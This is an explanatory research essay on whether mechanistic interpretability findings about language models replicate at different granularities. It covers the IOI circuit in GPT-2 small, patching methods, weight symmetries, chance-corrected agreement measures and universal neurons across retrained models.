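# At what level of detail do mechanistic findings about language models replicate?

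## What is a mechanistic claim, and what counts as replicating one?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that explains what a neural network does by identifying the job each of its parts performs. Most of this research is on language models, which take in text and predict what comes next. Its results are mechanistic claims, which are statements that a named part of a model does a particular job in producing a behaviour. An example is "Head 9 of layer 9 copies the name that completes the sentence." The named part may be a single connection among tens of thousands, a group of neighbouring layers, or the whole model. The granularity of a claim is the size of the part it names.

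Researchers usually establish such a claim on one trained model, with one method and one set of example sentences. But training starts from random weights, and a second run from a different random start produces a model that performs about as well but has different final weights. Another competent analyst might also have picked a different method or different sentences. Anyone relying on the claim needs to know whether it would still hold after each of these changes, and the answer may depend on whether the claim is about a head, a layer or an overall procedure.

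### The parts of a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the rest of the computation in terms of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. A final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token.

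Layers come in two types, which alternate. An attention layer moves information between token positions, and its units are attention heads. At each position, a head forms a query and compares it with a key at every earlier position. How well they match determines how much weight that earlier position gets. The head then outputs a weighted mixture of the values at those positions, which contain the information it moves. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and the layer's output is the sum of theirs.

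The other type is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. It computes W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where x is the input vector, the W's and b's are learned weights, and φ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each number separately. Each number φ outputs is one neuron's activation. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

Most of the examples below use GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and its residual stream has 768 dimensions. Researchers write "head 9.6" for head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

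### What analysts add: features and circuits

Unlike heads and neurons, which are built into the model, sparse autoencoder (SAE) features come from a second network that is trained separately. Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. An SAE is meant to undo this mixing by rewriting the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, together with the inputs that activate it, is a feature. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) uses a public SAE for GPT-2 small that re-describes the 768 numbers of the stream with 24,576 features. Feature 17,491, for example, responds to text about cryptographic keys.

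A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and the connections (edges) between them that is said to carry out a task. An edge means that one part takes as input what another added to the residual stream. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, treating each attention head's query, key and value inputs as separate, so the number of possible circuits is enormous. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, define a circuit operationally as any sparse set of parts and connections that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance. They accept that this definition depends on the search method.

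### One task at several sizes

The standard test case is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the wrong name's, averaged 3.56.

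They traced the behaviour to 26 heads in seven classes. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) pass that signal to the end of the sentence. The signal steers name mover heads away from John, so they attend to Mary and copy her name into the output. Several other classes support, counteract or substitute for these. The table gives a claim about the task at each size of unit.

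| Unit | Claim about IOI in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|
| Edge | S-inhibition heads such as 8.10 write into the queries of the name movers and turn their attention away from the repeated name. |
| Feature | A direction in the output of layer 5's attention is active when a name is a duplicate that came before the word "and". |
| Attention head | Head 9.9 attends to the name that does not repeat and copies it. |
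| Layer | The first MLP layer is the only one whose removal, on its own, spoils performance. |
| Layer band | The late layers carry the behaviour. |
| Circuit | Twenty-six heads reproduce 87% of the logit difference. |
| Whole model | The model finds the names, drops the repeated one and outputs the one that is left. |

The feature claim comes from *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), and the layer-band claim is one of the statements Mahale derives mechanically from circuits. The other claims come from Wang and colleagues, who did not examine individual neurons, so the table has no neuron row. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give an invented example of a neuron claim, in which neuron 42 of layer 1 turns the combination "Nobel Peace" into a high score for "Prize".

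These claims can be true or false separately. The three-step procedure in the last row could be right whichever heads carry it out, and head 9.9 could copy names even if head 8.10 didn't contribute. Even a claim about the whole model needs its scoring rule stated. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi measured 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small on 300 prompts of the same kind, but they required the model to produce the correct name as its next word, not just rank it above the other name.

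### How researchers test such claims

In ablation, the simplest test, researchers replace a part's output with something uninformative and see what changes. Zero ablation uses zeros, but later parts may rely on the ordinary average of that output, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. They preferred mean ablation, which uses the part's average output over a set of reference sentences. Their reference sentences had three unrelated names, so the average kept the information that a name was present but not which name it was. To score a circuit, they ablated everything outside it. The logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, which gives the faithfulness figure of 87%. To their surprise, when they ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over the copying.

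Activation patching replaces a part's output with the output the same part had on a different input. It takes three runs. The analyst runs the model on a clean prompt and stores the activations, does the same with a corrupted prompt (say, one where Mary repeats and John is the answer), and then runs one of the two again with a single activation swapped in from the other. If Y is the output score, x the clean prompt, x′ the corrupted one and M(·) the activation of the part, the effect is

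S = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x)),

the patched run minus the clean run, as Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write it. This direction, corrupted into clean, is noising, and it tests whether the part is necessary. Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run and tests whether the part is sufficient to restore the answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy example to show why noising and denoising can give different results. Suppose part C needs both A and B. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both, while denoising A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough for C, denoising finds both and noising finds neither. Backup heads are an example of this second case. The choice of corrupted prompt also matters, since patching detects only parts that respond to the differences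 between the two prompts. Path patching, a finer variant, lets the swapped activation reach only one chosen receiver. Wang and colleagues used it to test the connection from S-inhibition heads to name movers.

Attribution patching estimates the same quantity without running every patch. Exact scores for every edge take two runs per edge and prompt, or about 65,000 runs per prompt in GPT-2 small. Attribution patching instead multiplies the gradient, the rate at which the output score changes when an activation moves slightly, by the actual difference M(x′) − M(x). According to *AtP* (2024), this scores every part at once with two forward passes and one backward pass. The method assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation. When *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimates with true patching effects, they explained only 27% of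 the variance and were about twice as large as the true effects. In one robot-control model, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between the two (r = 0.089). The accuracy of a list of important edges from attribution patching therefore has to be checked for each model.

### Four ways to test a claim again

Researchers can try to replicate a claim about GPT-2 small on that model alone, but they need other models to test a claim about how transformers solve the task. Papers do not always make clear which kind of claim they intend. Wang and colleagues hoped that the phenomena they described would appear in broader circumstances. In their first look at the larger GPT-2 medium, a few heads again directly affected the output, but not all of them attended to the two names.

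Changing the model seed means retraining the language model from new random weights, often with a new order of training data. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small open model, that differ only in seed. They looked for the smallest set of heads whose outputs, when copied from a second prompt, make the model prefer that prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. All ten runs were 91 to 99% accurate on IOI. Two runs needed one head, four needed two, and three needed three. In the last run, the smallest set the search found had five.

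Changing the tool seed means retraining the interpretability tool from a different random initialization while keeping the language model fixed. This applies to SAEs, whose dictionaries are learned from a random initialization, but not to claims based on activation patching, which involves no training.

A new estimator is a different procedure for scoring the parts of the same model, such as ablation in place of patching. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) re-analysed IOI in GPT-2 small using SAE features, which it traced back to attention heads. It found the same classes of heads but matched the S-inhibition role to 7.3, 7.6 and 8.10, where Wang and colleagues had 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Whether that is a replication depends on whether the original claim was about the role or the list of heads. How much two such lists must overlap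 to beat chance is a separate question. The prompts also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the estimator.

New data means new prompts for the same task. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that GPT-2 small often fails when the object handed over is "the keys", and that the cryptographic-keys feature was the strongest correlate of failure. When they redrew the prompts five times, the failure rate on "the keys" stayed between 75.0% and 93.3%, but the feature was the top correlate in only one draw. They call this a check across random seeds, and Mahale also varies a "seed". In both papers the seed selects the prompts, so varying it doesn't test whether a finding holds when the model is retrained.

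A finding can pass one of these tests and fail another, because each test varies one ingredient and holds the others at whatever values the analyst chose. Méloux and colleagues point out that a circuit depends on both the model and the estimation pipeline. If two retrained models yield similar circuits under attribution patching, the models may be alike, or the approximation may introduce the same error in both. A head that appears under every estimator in GPT-2 small may still have no counterpart in a retrained model.

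Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) repeated parts of the IOI study on a single model using *MURANO*, a software framework for interpretability experiments. Patching picked out the same three name movers, 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0, as the heads with the strongest helpful effect. But mean-ablating these heads did not reduce the logit difference, which rose from 3.484 to 3.520. Backup heads are the likely reason, given what the original study found. So the claim that these heads write the answer replicated, but the claim that they are necessary did not. The claim that the S-inhibition signal acts through the name movers' queries replicated only in part. Cutting that signal lowered the score by 28.9% of the gap between clean and corrupted runs for 9.9 and by 22.8% for 10.0, but raised it by 4.9% for 9.6.

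A re-test can also return a different list of edges even when the underlying computation is the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a sequence-copying task and changed only how common the prompt tokens were in the training data. The search returned different edges each time, but the circuits worked about as well on one another's prompts, so they apparently perform the same computation.

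### Why "head 3 of layer 4" need not recur

Some differences between two trained models are only differences of labelling. Take the MLP formula above and let P be a permutation matrix, one that reorders a list. Replace W₁ with PW₁, b₁ with Pb₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ. Since φ treats each number separately, reordering before φ is the same as reordering after it, and PᵀP cancels:

W₂Pᵀφ(PW₁x + Pb₁) + b₂ = W₂PᵀPφ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

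A layer's neurons can be reordered, along with their weights, without changing the model's output. So can its attention heads, because the layer adds up their outputs and a sum does not depend on order. Twelve heads have 479,001,600 equivalent orderings. No head slot has a special role at the start of training, so Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, sees no intrinsic reason why a given slot should perform the same function in two models. Even if a head in layer 4 performed the same function in both models, it would be in slot 3 both times only by chance. Layers cannot be reordered this way, because layer 5 uses layer 4's output, so the layer number at least could replicate.

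The residual stream has a larger freedom. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate it, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour, so that the individual coordinates of the stream have no special standing. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove an exact version. It holds when the normalisation step between layers is RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its length. Rotation leaves length alone, so for any rotation matrix Q,

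RMSNorm(xQ)Qᵀ = RMSNorm(x).

We can rotate everything that writes to the residual stream by Q, and undo the rotation in everything that reads from it, without changing the model's outputs. GPT-2's LayerNorm breaks this symmetry because it also subtracts the average of the coordinates and rescales each one, but we can fold those two operations into the neighbouring matrices to get an equivalent model with RMSNorm. The symmetry does not extend to neurons, because φ acts on each one separately. Unlike a neuron, "coordinate 300 of the stream" therefore has no identity apart from its index. SAE features are directions in a space of this kind, so comparing them across models requires either aligning the two spaces first or comparing the inputs that activate each feature.

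Much of the difference between independently trained models seems to be relabelling. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, searched for the reorderings and the rotation that best line up two GPT-2 models. After alignment, they could blend the two sets of weights along a straight line with little or no rise in error. Relabelling cannot explain all of the difference, because reordering heads never changes how many are needed, and He and colleagues found runs that needed one head and runs that needed three. But a different head count does not always mean a different computation. Theus and colleagues point out that one head is equivalent to two copies with its output divided between them, so a model with a spare head could do the same job with one head or two.

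### Five ways for parts to correspond

If the label cannot recur, anyone making a claim about more than one model has to specify what should recur. Trott proposes five axes along which parts of two models may correspond, borrowing from neuroscience, where researchers match cell types across animals by what the cells do, when they develop and how they connect. The example claims here are made-up illustrations for IOI, not findings.

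Function is whether the parts do the same job, wherever they are in the model, as in "every retrained model has heads that copy the non-repeated name to the end of the sentence". Position can be absolute ("these heads are in layer 9") or relative to the model's depth ("they are about three-quarters of the way up"), and only relative position makes sense when comparing models with different numbers of layers. Development is when the part appears in training, as in "name movers form after about two billion tokens". Relation is how parts interact, for example "name movers take their queries from heads in earlier layers that attend to the repeated name". Configuration is about geometry, for example "the weights of name movers always occupy the same region of weight space".

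A mechanism may correspond across models on some axes but not others. Trott's best candidate for a general mechanism is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. Earlier studies found correspondence on four of the five axes: heads with that function appear in models of many sizes, at similar points in training, at similar relative depths, and paired with a head that attends to the previous token. In Trott's own experiment, the time at which these previous-token heads developed was far more consistent across seeds than their position. He thinks two parts probably need to share only their function to count as implementing the same thing, and he treats agreement on the other axes as further evidence that the match is real.

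## When does a coarser claim agree only because it is coarser?

Two analysts guessing at random will name the same third of GPT-2 small's layers far more often than the same attention head, because there are three thirds and 144 heads. Coarse claims would therefore agree more often than fine ones even if they had nothing to do with the model. To tell replication from luck, we need to know how much agreement guessing would produce at each level of detail, which depends on how agreement is measured.

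### Measures of agreement and their chance levels

Circuits and lists of important heads are sets. The usual way to compare two sets is the Jaccard index, the number of items they share divided by the number in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

It runs from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. Suppose two analyses each draw k parts at random from E. Each part in one set has probability k/E of being in the other, so the sets share k²/E parts on average and together contain 2k − k²/E different parts. Dividing gives the chance level:

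J_chance ≈ (k²/E) / (2k − k²/E) = k/(2E − k).

For two random circuits of 200 edges among GPT-2 small's 32,491, the formula gives an expected Jaccard index of 0.0031. The formula is approximate because the average of a ratio differs slightly from the ratio of the averages. *Regularized Greedy Column Subset Selection* (2018) reports the expected value for random sets beside each observed Jaccard index, which is good practice because the chance level rises with the size of the sets. For example, any two sets of 9 items chosen from the same 10 share at least 8, so their Jaccard index is at least 0.8.

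Statisticians met this problem when studying how consistently an algorithm picks the input variables for a classifier. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposed counting the r shared items and rescaling the count so that random sets average 0 and identical sets score 1:

I = (r − k²/E) / (k − k²/E).

*On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms* (Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, 2018) checked 15 measures of feature selection stability against five requirements. The Jaccard index met all of them except correction for chance.

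SAE features are directions, so researchers compare them by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. They match each feature in one dictionary to the feature in the other with the highest cosine. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) count a feature as reappearing if this cosine is at least 0.7. They let several features share a match, but requiring one-to-one pairs gave nearly the same set of matched features (a Jaccard index of 0.978).

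Chance matches at that threshold are very unlikely. As *Outperforming Word2Vec on Analogy Tasks with Random Projections* (2014) explains, random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles, even the closest pair in a large set. The best of n random matches in d dimensions has a cosine of roughly √(2 ln n / d), or about 0.16 for 16,384 features in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. Real dictionaries are less evenly spread than random vectors, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, randomly rotated one trained dictionary, which preserves the angles within it but destroys any correspondence with the other. No match then reached 0.7.

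A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so a match that beats chance could still be a different feature. Lim and colleagues therefore checked whether matched features were active on the same tokens. The median correlation was 0.90 for the best match and at most 0.03 for the second best.

Other claims are categories, such as "early", "middle" or "late". Suppose N defensible analyses each yield one claim, and n_c of them yield claim c. The flip rate is the probability that two of these analyses, picked at random, disagree:

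F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)].

The modal share is the fraction of analyses that yield the most common claim. If the claim is "early layers" in 60 of 100 analyses, "late layers" in 30 and "middle layers" in 10, the modal share is 0.6 and the flip rate is 1 − (60·59 + 30·29 + 10·9)/(100·99) = 0.545.

The flip rate is the share of pairs of analyses that disagree. For a claim with m categories, it cannot exceed about 1 − 1/m, which it reaches when the analyses split evenly among the categories. This maximum is about 50% for two categories and 92% for twelve. In a multiverse study that ran thousands of defensible analyses of one task in GPT-2 small, Mahale found flip rates from 39.5% with two categories to 76.8% with twelve, but every rate was between 77% and 88% of its maximum.

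The flip rate F doesn't show how much agreement to expect by chance. Shuffling the claims among the analyses leaves every n_c unchanged, so F doesn't change either. The chance level has to be estimated separately, for instance by generating claims from random circuits with the same rule used for real ones.

Cohen's kappa applies when two analyses judge the same items, such as whether each of two circuits answers each prompt correctly. It is

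κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected if the judgements were independent. Two circuits that are each right on 90% of prompts would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them even if their errors were unrelated. An observed agreement of 82% therefore gives a kappa of 0.

### Ten heads against one layer band

Suppose two analyses each select 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, and the two lists have an average Jaccard index of 0.2 over many repetitions. Each analysis also selects one of three equal layer bands, and the two choices match half the time. By chance, the Jaccard index for the heads would average about 10/(288 − 10) = 0.036 (more exactly, 0.038), and the bands would match 1/3 of the time. Whether the heads or the bands replicate better depends on how we correct for chance.

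| Measure | Heads | Bands |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Chance level | 0.036 | 0.333 |
| Observed ÷ chance | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| Observed − chance | 0.164 | 0.167 |
| (Observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Same correction, using the number of shared heads | 0.28 | 0.25 |

Dividing agreement by its chance level favours the heads, because the ratio can't exceed one over the chance level. Perfect agreement would score only 3 for bands but 28 for heads. The ratio does indicate roughly how hard the result would be to get by luck. A Jaccard index of 0.2 means the lists share just over three heads, and two random lists share three or more only about 2% of the time, whereas random guesses about the band match a third of the time.

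The kappa-style correction favours the bands. It puts observed agreement on a scale from 0 at chance to 1 at perfect agreement. Suppose a fraction s of comparisons agree for a real reason and the rest are guesses. Observed agreement is then s + (1 − s) × chance, and solving for s gives the correction in the table. We would therefore expect a score of 0.25 if a quarter of the band comparisons replicated and the rest were guesses. The correction is useful for judging how reliably a claim will recur, but it gives perfect agreement on one of three bands the same score as perfect agreement on ten heads.

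Subtracting chance agreement from observed agreement makes the two almost equal. Even the kappa-style result depends on using the Jaccard index, which gives partial overlap a low score. Two lists of ten heads that share a third of their heads score only 0.2. Kuncheva's index instead corrects the number of shared heads (3.33 observed, 0.69 expected by chance), which puts the heads slightly ahead again. We can't tell from these numbers alone which granularity replicates better. If a paper reports the observed agreement, the chance level and the size of the sets, readers can apply whichever correction fits their question.

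### How much a claim rules out

A finer claim is less likely to be matched by chance because it rules out more alternatives. Naming one band out of three rules out two others, while naming ten heads out of 144 rules out all but one of about 770 trillion possible lists. Each alternative ruled out is also another possible re-test result that would contradict the claim.

For nested categories, this trade-off follows from logic alone. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) calls one variable a refinement of another if each value of the coarser variable corresponds to a set of values of the finer one. Heads refine layers in this sense. Two analyses that name the same head must also name the same layer, so agreement on the layer is always at least as common as agreement on the head. We therefore can't interpret a finding that "the layer replicated better than the head" until we know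 how much of a difference to expect from nesting alone.

Overlap scores can fall when a claim is made coarser. The lists {4.1, 4.2, 5.3} and {4.1, 4.2, 6.3} share two of four distinct heads, for a Jaccard index of 0.5. Their layers, {4, 5} and {4, 6}, share one of three, for an index of 0.33.

A claim that rules out nothing always replicates. Researchers can test whether a network implements an algorithm by looking for a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that such a map exists for any network and any algorithm, under fairly mild assumptions, if the map can be arbitrarily complex. The claim that the model implements a given algorithm would then hold for every seed and every dataset. A claim about the whole model is informative only if it limits which maps an analyst may use.

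Coarse descriptions can also agree by more than chance. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes an SAE with 15 features, trained on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Across five tool seeds, 93.3% of features had a one-to-one match with a cosine above 0.7, compared with about 30% for much larger SAEs in earlier work. Chance matches at that threshold are negligible for both sizes, so they do not explain the difference.

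Philosophers of science also prefer some coarse claims because they explain better. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) discusses Stephen Yablo's example of a pigeon that pecks at any red target. When it pecks at a scarlet one, "because it was red" is a better explanation than "because it was scarlet". Both are true, but the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson target too. The same reasoning applies to backup name movers in the IOI task. If several late heads can copy the name, "the late layers copy it" may identify the cause better than a claim about head 9.9.

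Testing a coarse causal claim is harder, though. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) points out that many different changes to small parts produce the same change in their average, and these changes need not have the same effect on anything else. For example, an analyst could weaken the late layers by ablating either the name movers or the heads that oppose them, and the logit difference might move in opposite directions. Two tests of "the late layers carry the behaviour" could therefore disagree because they used different interventions. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) calls the precise advantages and disadvantages of multi-level causal models a largely open problem.

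### A null model for each granularity

A null model is a procedure that produces claims without using any real information about the mechanism. The chance level of 1/3 for bands assumes a very simple null model, in which guesses fall evenly across the three bands. Realistic procedures may not spread their guesses evenly. Later layers in GPT-2 small receive more edges because they can read from more earlier parts. By Mahale's way of counting edges, 57% end in the last four layers, 33% in the middle four and 9% in the first four. If an analyst assigned each circuit to the band where most of its edges end, two random circuits of 200 edges would almost always both count as "late". Their perfect agreement would be no evidence of replication, but a correction based on 1/3 would still give it the top score. The chance level for bands should come from random circuits of the same size, assigned to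 bands by the same rule.

Comparisons between whole networks need the same care. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, studied scores for how similarly two networks represent the same n inputs. For scores based on overall geometry, the chance level grows with the width of the networks relative to n. It also grows with depth when researchers report only the best-matching pair of layers, because deeper networks have more pairs to search. Other scores measure the fraction of each input's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks. Their chance level for a single pair of layers is k/(n − 1) regardless of width, or about 0.01 for the 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs in the paper's main experiment.

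To correct any of these scores, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing of inputs between the two networks and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They take roughly the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores, τ, as the new zero:

s_cal = max[(s_obs − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0].

This is the kappa formula with a high percentile of the chance scores in place of their average. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, it reduced the correlation between language-model ability and centred kernel alignment, a geometric score, from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between ability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85.

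The correction can itself create a difference between the scores. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) traced part of the lost trend to calibrating a maximum over layers. For one family of language models, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, at mid depth or at the end, the trend was still positive after calibration. They conclude that convergence in overall geometry remains an open question.

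Some null models are also too easy to beat. *The Platonic Brain* (2026), a study of networks trained on brain recordings, builds its null by sliding one sequence of time windows along the other instead of shuffling the windows individually. This keeps neighbouring moments together, so a score has to exceed the similarity expected between any two smoothly changing signals. A comparable null for circuits might sample only sets of edges that connect the input to the output, as a working circuit must.

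### Effects near a cut-off

Circuits and lists of heads usually come from applying a cut-off to importance scores. If a part's true score is exactly at the cut-off, random error will put it above the cut-off in about half of all analyses, however small the error is. When each analysis selects a part with probability p, two analyses disagree about it with probability 2p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of one half when p is one half. With normally distributed errors, two analyses disagree 27% of the time about a part whose true score is one standard error above the cut-off, and 4% of the time if it is two standard errors above.

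A few such parts can noticeably lower the overlap between lists. Nogueira and colleagues show that the average number of parts two lists share equals the average list length minus the total variance in selection, the sum of p(1 − p) over all parts, where p is a part's probability of being selected. Suppose six heads always pass and eight sit exactly at the cut-off, so that each of the eight passes half the time. The lists have ten heads on average, but two lists share only eight on average, for a Jaccard index of about 0.67, even though every analysis measures the same fixed effects.

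This argument applies to units of any size. A whole-model effect that is at the significance cut-off on average will be significant in about half of studies, and the layer band named as dominant will change between studies when two bands are nearly tied. If the heads in a layer push the output in the same direction, their combined effect may be far from the cut-off. If they oppose one another, as some heads do in IOI, the combined effect may be closer to it. One granularity can therefore look more stable than another just because fewer of its effects are near the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.100, measurements of 0.099 and 0.101 lead to opposite claims although they differ by only 2%. Comparing the scores themselves, with their margins of error, avoids this problem.

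## Which neurons and attention heads recur when a language model is retrained?

Retraining a model scrambles the numbering of its neurons and attention heads, so researchers must match them by behaviour to tell whether one has recurred. They look for pairs of neurons that are active on the same text and pairs of heads that attend to the same tokens. Both searches find some close matches and many poor ones. Because each search compares many candidates, the best match can look fairly good even if the two parts are unrelated.

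### Neurons that are active on the same text

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compares neurons across five copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, which researchers at Stanford had trained from different random seeds. Gurnee and colleagues ran the models on 100 million tokens of text and computed the correlation between the activations of each neuron in one copy and those of every neuron in each of the other four copies of the same size. A correlation of 1 means that two neurons' activations rise and fall together. They assumed that a new seed is the smallest change one can make to a model, so the similarity between these copies should be an upper limit on what to expect after larger changes, such as new training data.

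To allow for luck in the search, they repeated it on random mixtures of neurons. They took the activations of all the neurons in a layer of the other model and multiplied them by a random matrix, which is roughly a rotation. The mixtures contain the same information as the original neurons, but no mixture corresponds to a single neuron. The excess correlation of neuron i is then

excess(i) = average over the other models of [maxⱼ ρ(i, j) − maxₖ ρ(i, k)],

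where ρ is the correlation, j runs over the neurons of the other model and k over the random mixtures. A neuron with an excess near zero has no better counterpart among the other model's neurons than among random mixtures of them. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, though they noted that there is no principled place to put the threshold.

By this standard, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) were universal, as were about 1.3% in Pythia-160m and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Whether a neuron had a counterpart depended little on which retrained model it was compared with. On average, a neuron's best correlation was only 0.049 higher in the model that matched it most closely than in the one that matched it least, out of the four other models. For universal neurons, the difference was 0.105.

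When a neuron in one model has no counterpart in another, the other model may still represent the same information across several neurons. Similarly, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that retrained models share their feature directions in the residual stream up to a rotation.

### What the recurring neurons do

Most universal neurons are barely active on most text and occasionally very active, as one would expect of a neuron that detects one specific thing. The activations of other neurons mostly follow a rough bell curve. Gurnee and colleagues used several hundred automatic tests to sort the universal neurons into families. The most common family responds to one particular word or word fragment and sits mainly in the first two layers. Eighteen of the 26 letters had a universal neuron that responded to the letter and, more weakly, to tokens beginning with it. Other families respond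 to the previous token, to the position in the text, to grammatical features such as negation or plurals, or to topics such as places in Canada. Many of these neurons had near-duplicates in the same model. For example, 105 neurons responded to the marker at the beginning of a text.

In the later layers, almost all universal neurons act directly on the output. Prediction neurons raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050, and suppression neurons lower it. In all five seeds of GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons became more common from about halfway through the model, and suppression neurons became much more common at the very end. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters had largely the same pattern. The mix of neuron types at each depth therefore recurred, although only about one neuron in eighty had a close counterpart.

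The evidence for some other roles comes from fewer models. Neuron 945 in the last layer of one GPT-2 medium has large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. When Gurnee and colleagues increased its activation, the model's predictions became less confident, while the ranking of the correct token hardly changed. The neuron does this by enlarging the residual stream just before the final normalisation step, which then shrinks everything else in the stream. Gurnee and colleagues also found a similar neuron in one copy of GPT-2 small. These two cases suggest that the role can recur, but they do not establish that every retrained model has such a neuron.

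### How much the share depends on the score

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) applied nearly the same score to five seeds of GPT-2 small at three points in training, using 5 million tokens of text. The table gives the percentage of neurons that counted as universal at each of three thresholds.

| Training steps | Excess above 0.4 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.6 |
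|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Moving the threshold by 0.1 roughly doubles or halves the share of neurons that count as universal, so "1 to 5% of neurons are universal" is hard to interpret without the threshold. The 5.71% is also not directly comparable with the 4.2% in the earlier study, because Nandan and colleagues applied the threshold to each pair of models separately, whereas Gurnee and colleagues averaged over four models before applying it.

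The set of universal neurons was fairly stable during training. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. This share was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in layers 2 to 5.

Nandan and colleagues also tested whether universal neurons matter more than others. Zeroing all of them changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing all the non-universal neurons reportedly changed them very little. The second result is hard to believe, because non-universal neurons are about 94% of the total, and in the original IOI study, removing a single MLP layer spoiled performance on the task. Someone should repeat the ablation with equal numbers of neurons from both groups before anyone concludes that the universal neurons account for most of the model's performance.

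It is also unclear why GPT-2 medium had a smaller share of universal neurons than GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that larger models may have fewer of them, but left the question open. Shi and colleagues point out that the score itself could produce the difference. Its baseline is the best correlation among random mixtures, which may grow faster with model size than the best correlation among real neurons. The excess over the baseline would then shrink even if neurons recurred just as well. Shi and colleagues suggest recomputing the shares with one fixed baseline for all sizes.

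The Pythia result makes each explanation less likely to be complete. Pythia-160m has as many layers and neurons as GPT-2 small, but its share of universal neurons matches that of GPT-2 medium, which has 2.7 times as many neurons. Gurnee and colleagues also report that baseline correlations were almost identical in Pythia-160m and GPT-2 medium, and that GPT-2 small was the outlier. GPT-2 small also differs from the other two models in that more of its neurons have similar weights. Because the score lets several neurons match the same neuron in another model, it counts each near-duplicate separately, which could account for some of the extra universal neurons.

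None of these corrections would raise a few per cent to a majority. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Position* that a statement such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" describes a model at the wrong level, because it captures an implementation detail. The evidence supports this conclusion for most neurons, even if we ignore the neuron's number and look for any neuron with the same behaviour. The exceptions are neurons with simple functions, such as responding to a letter or to a comma in the previous token.

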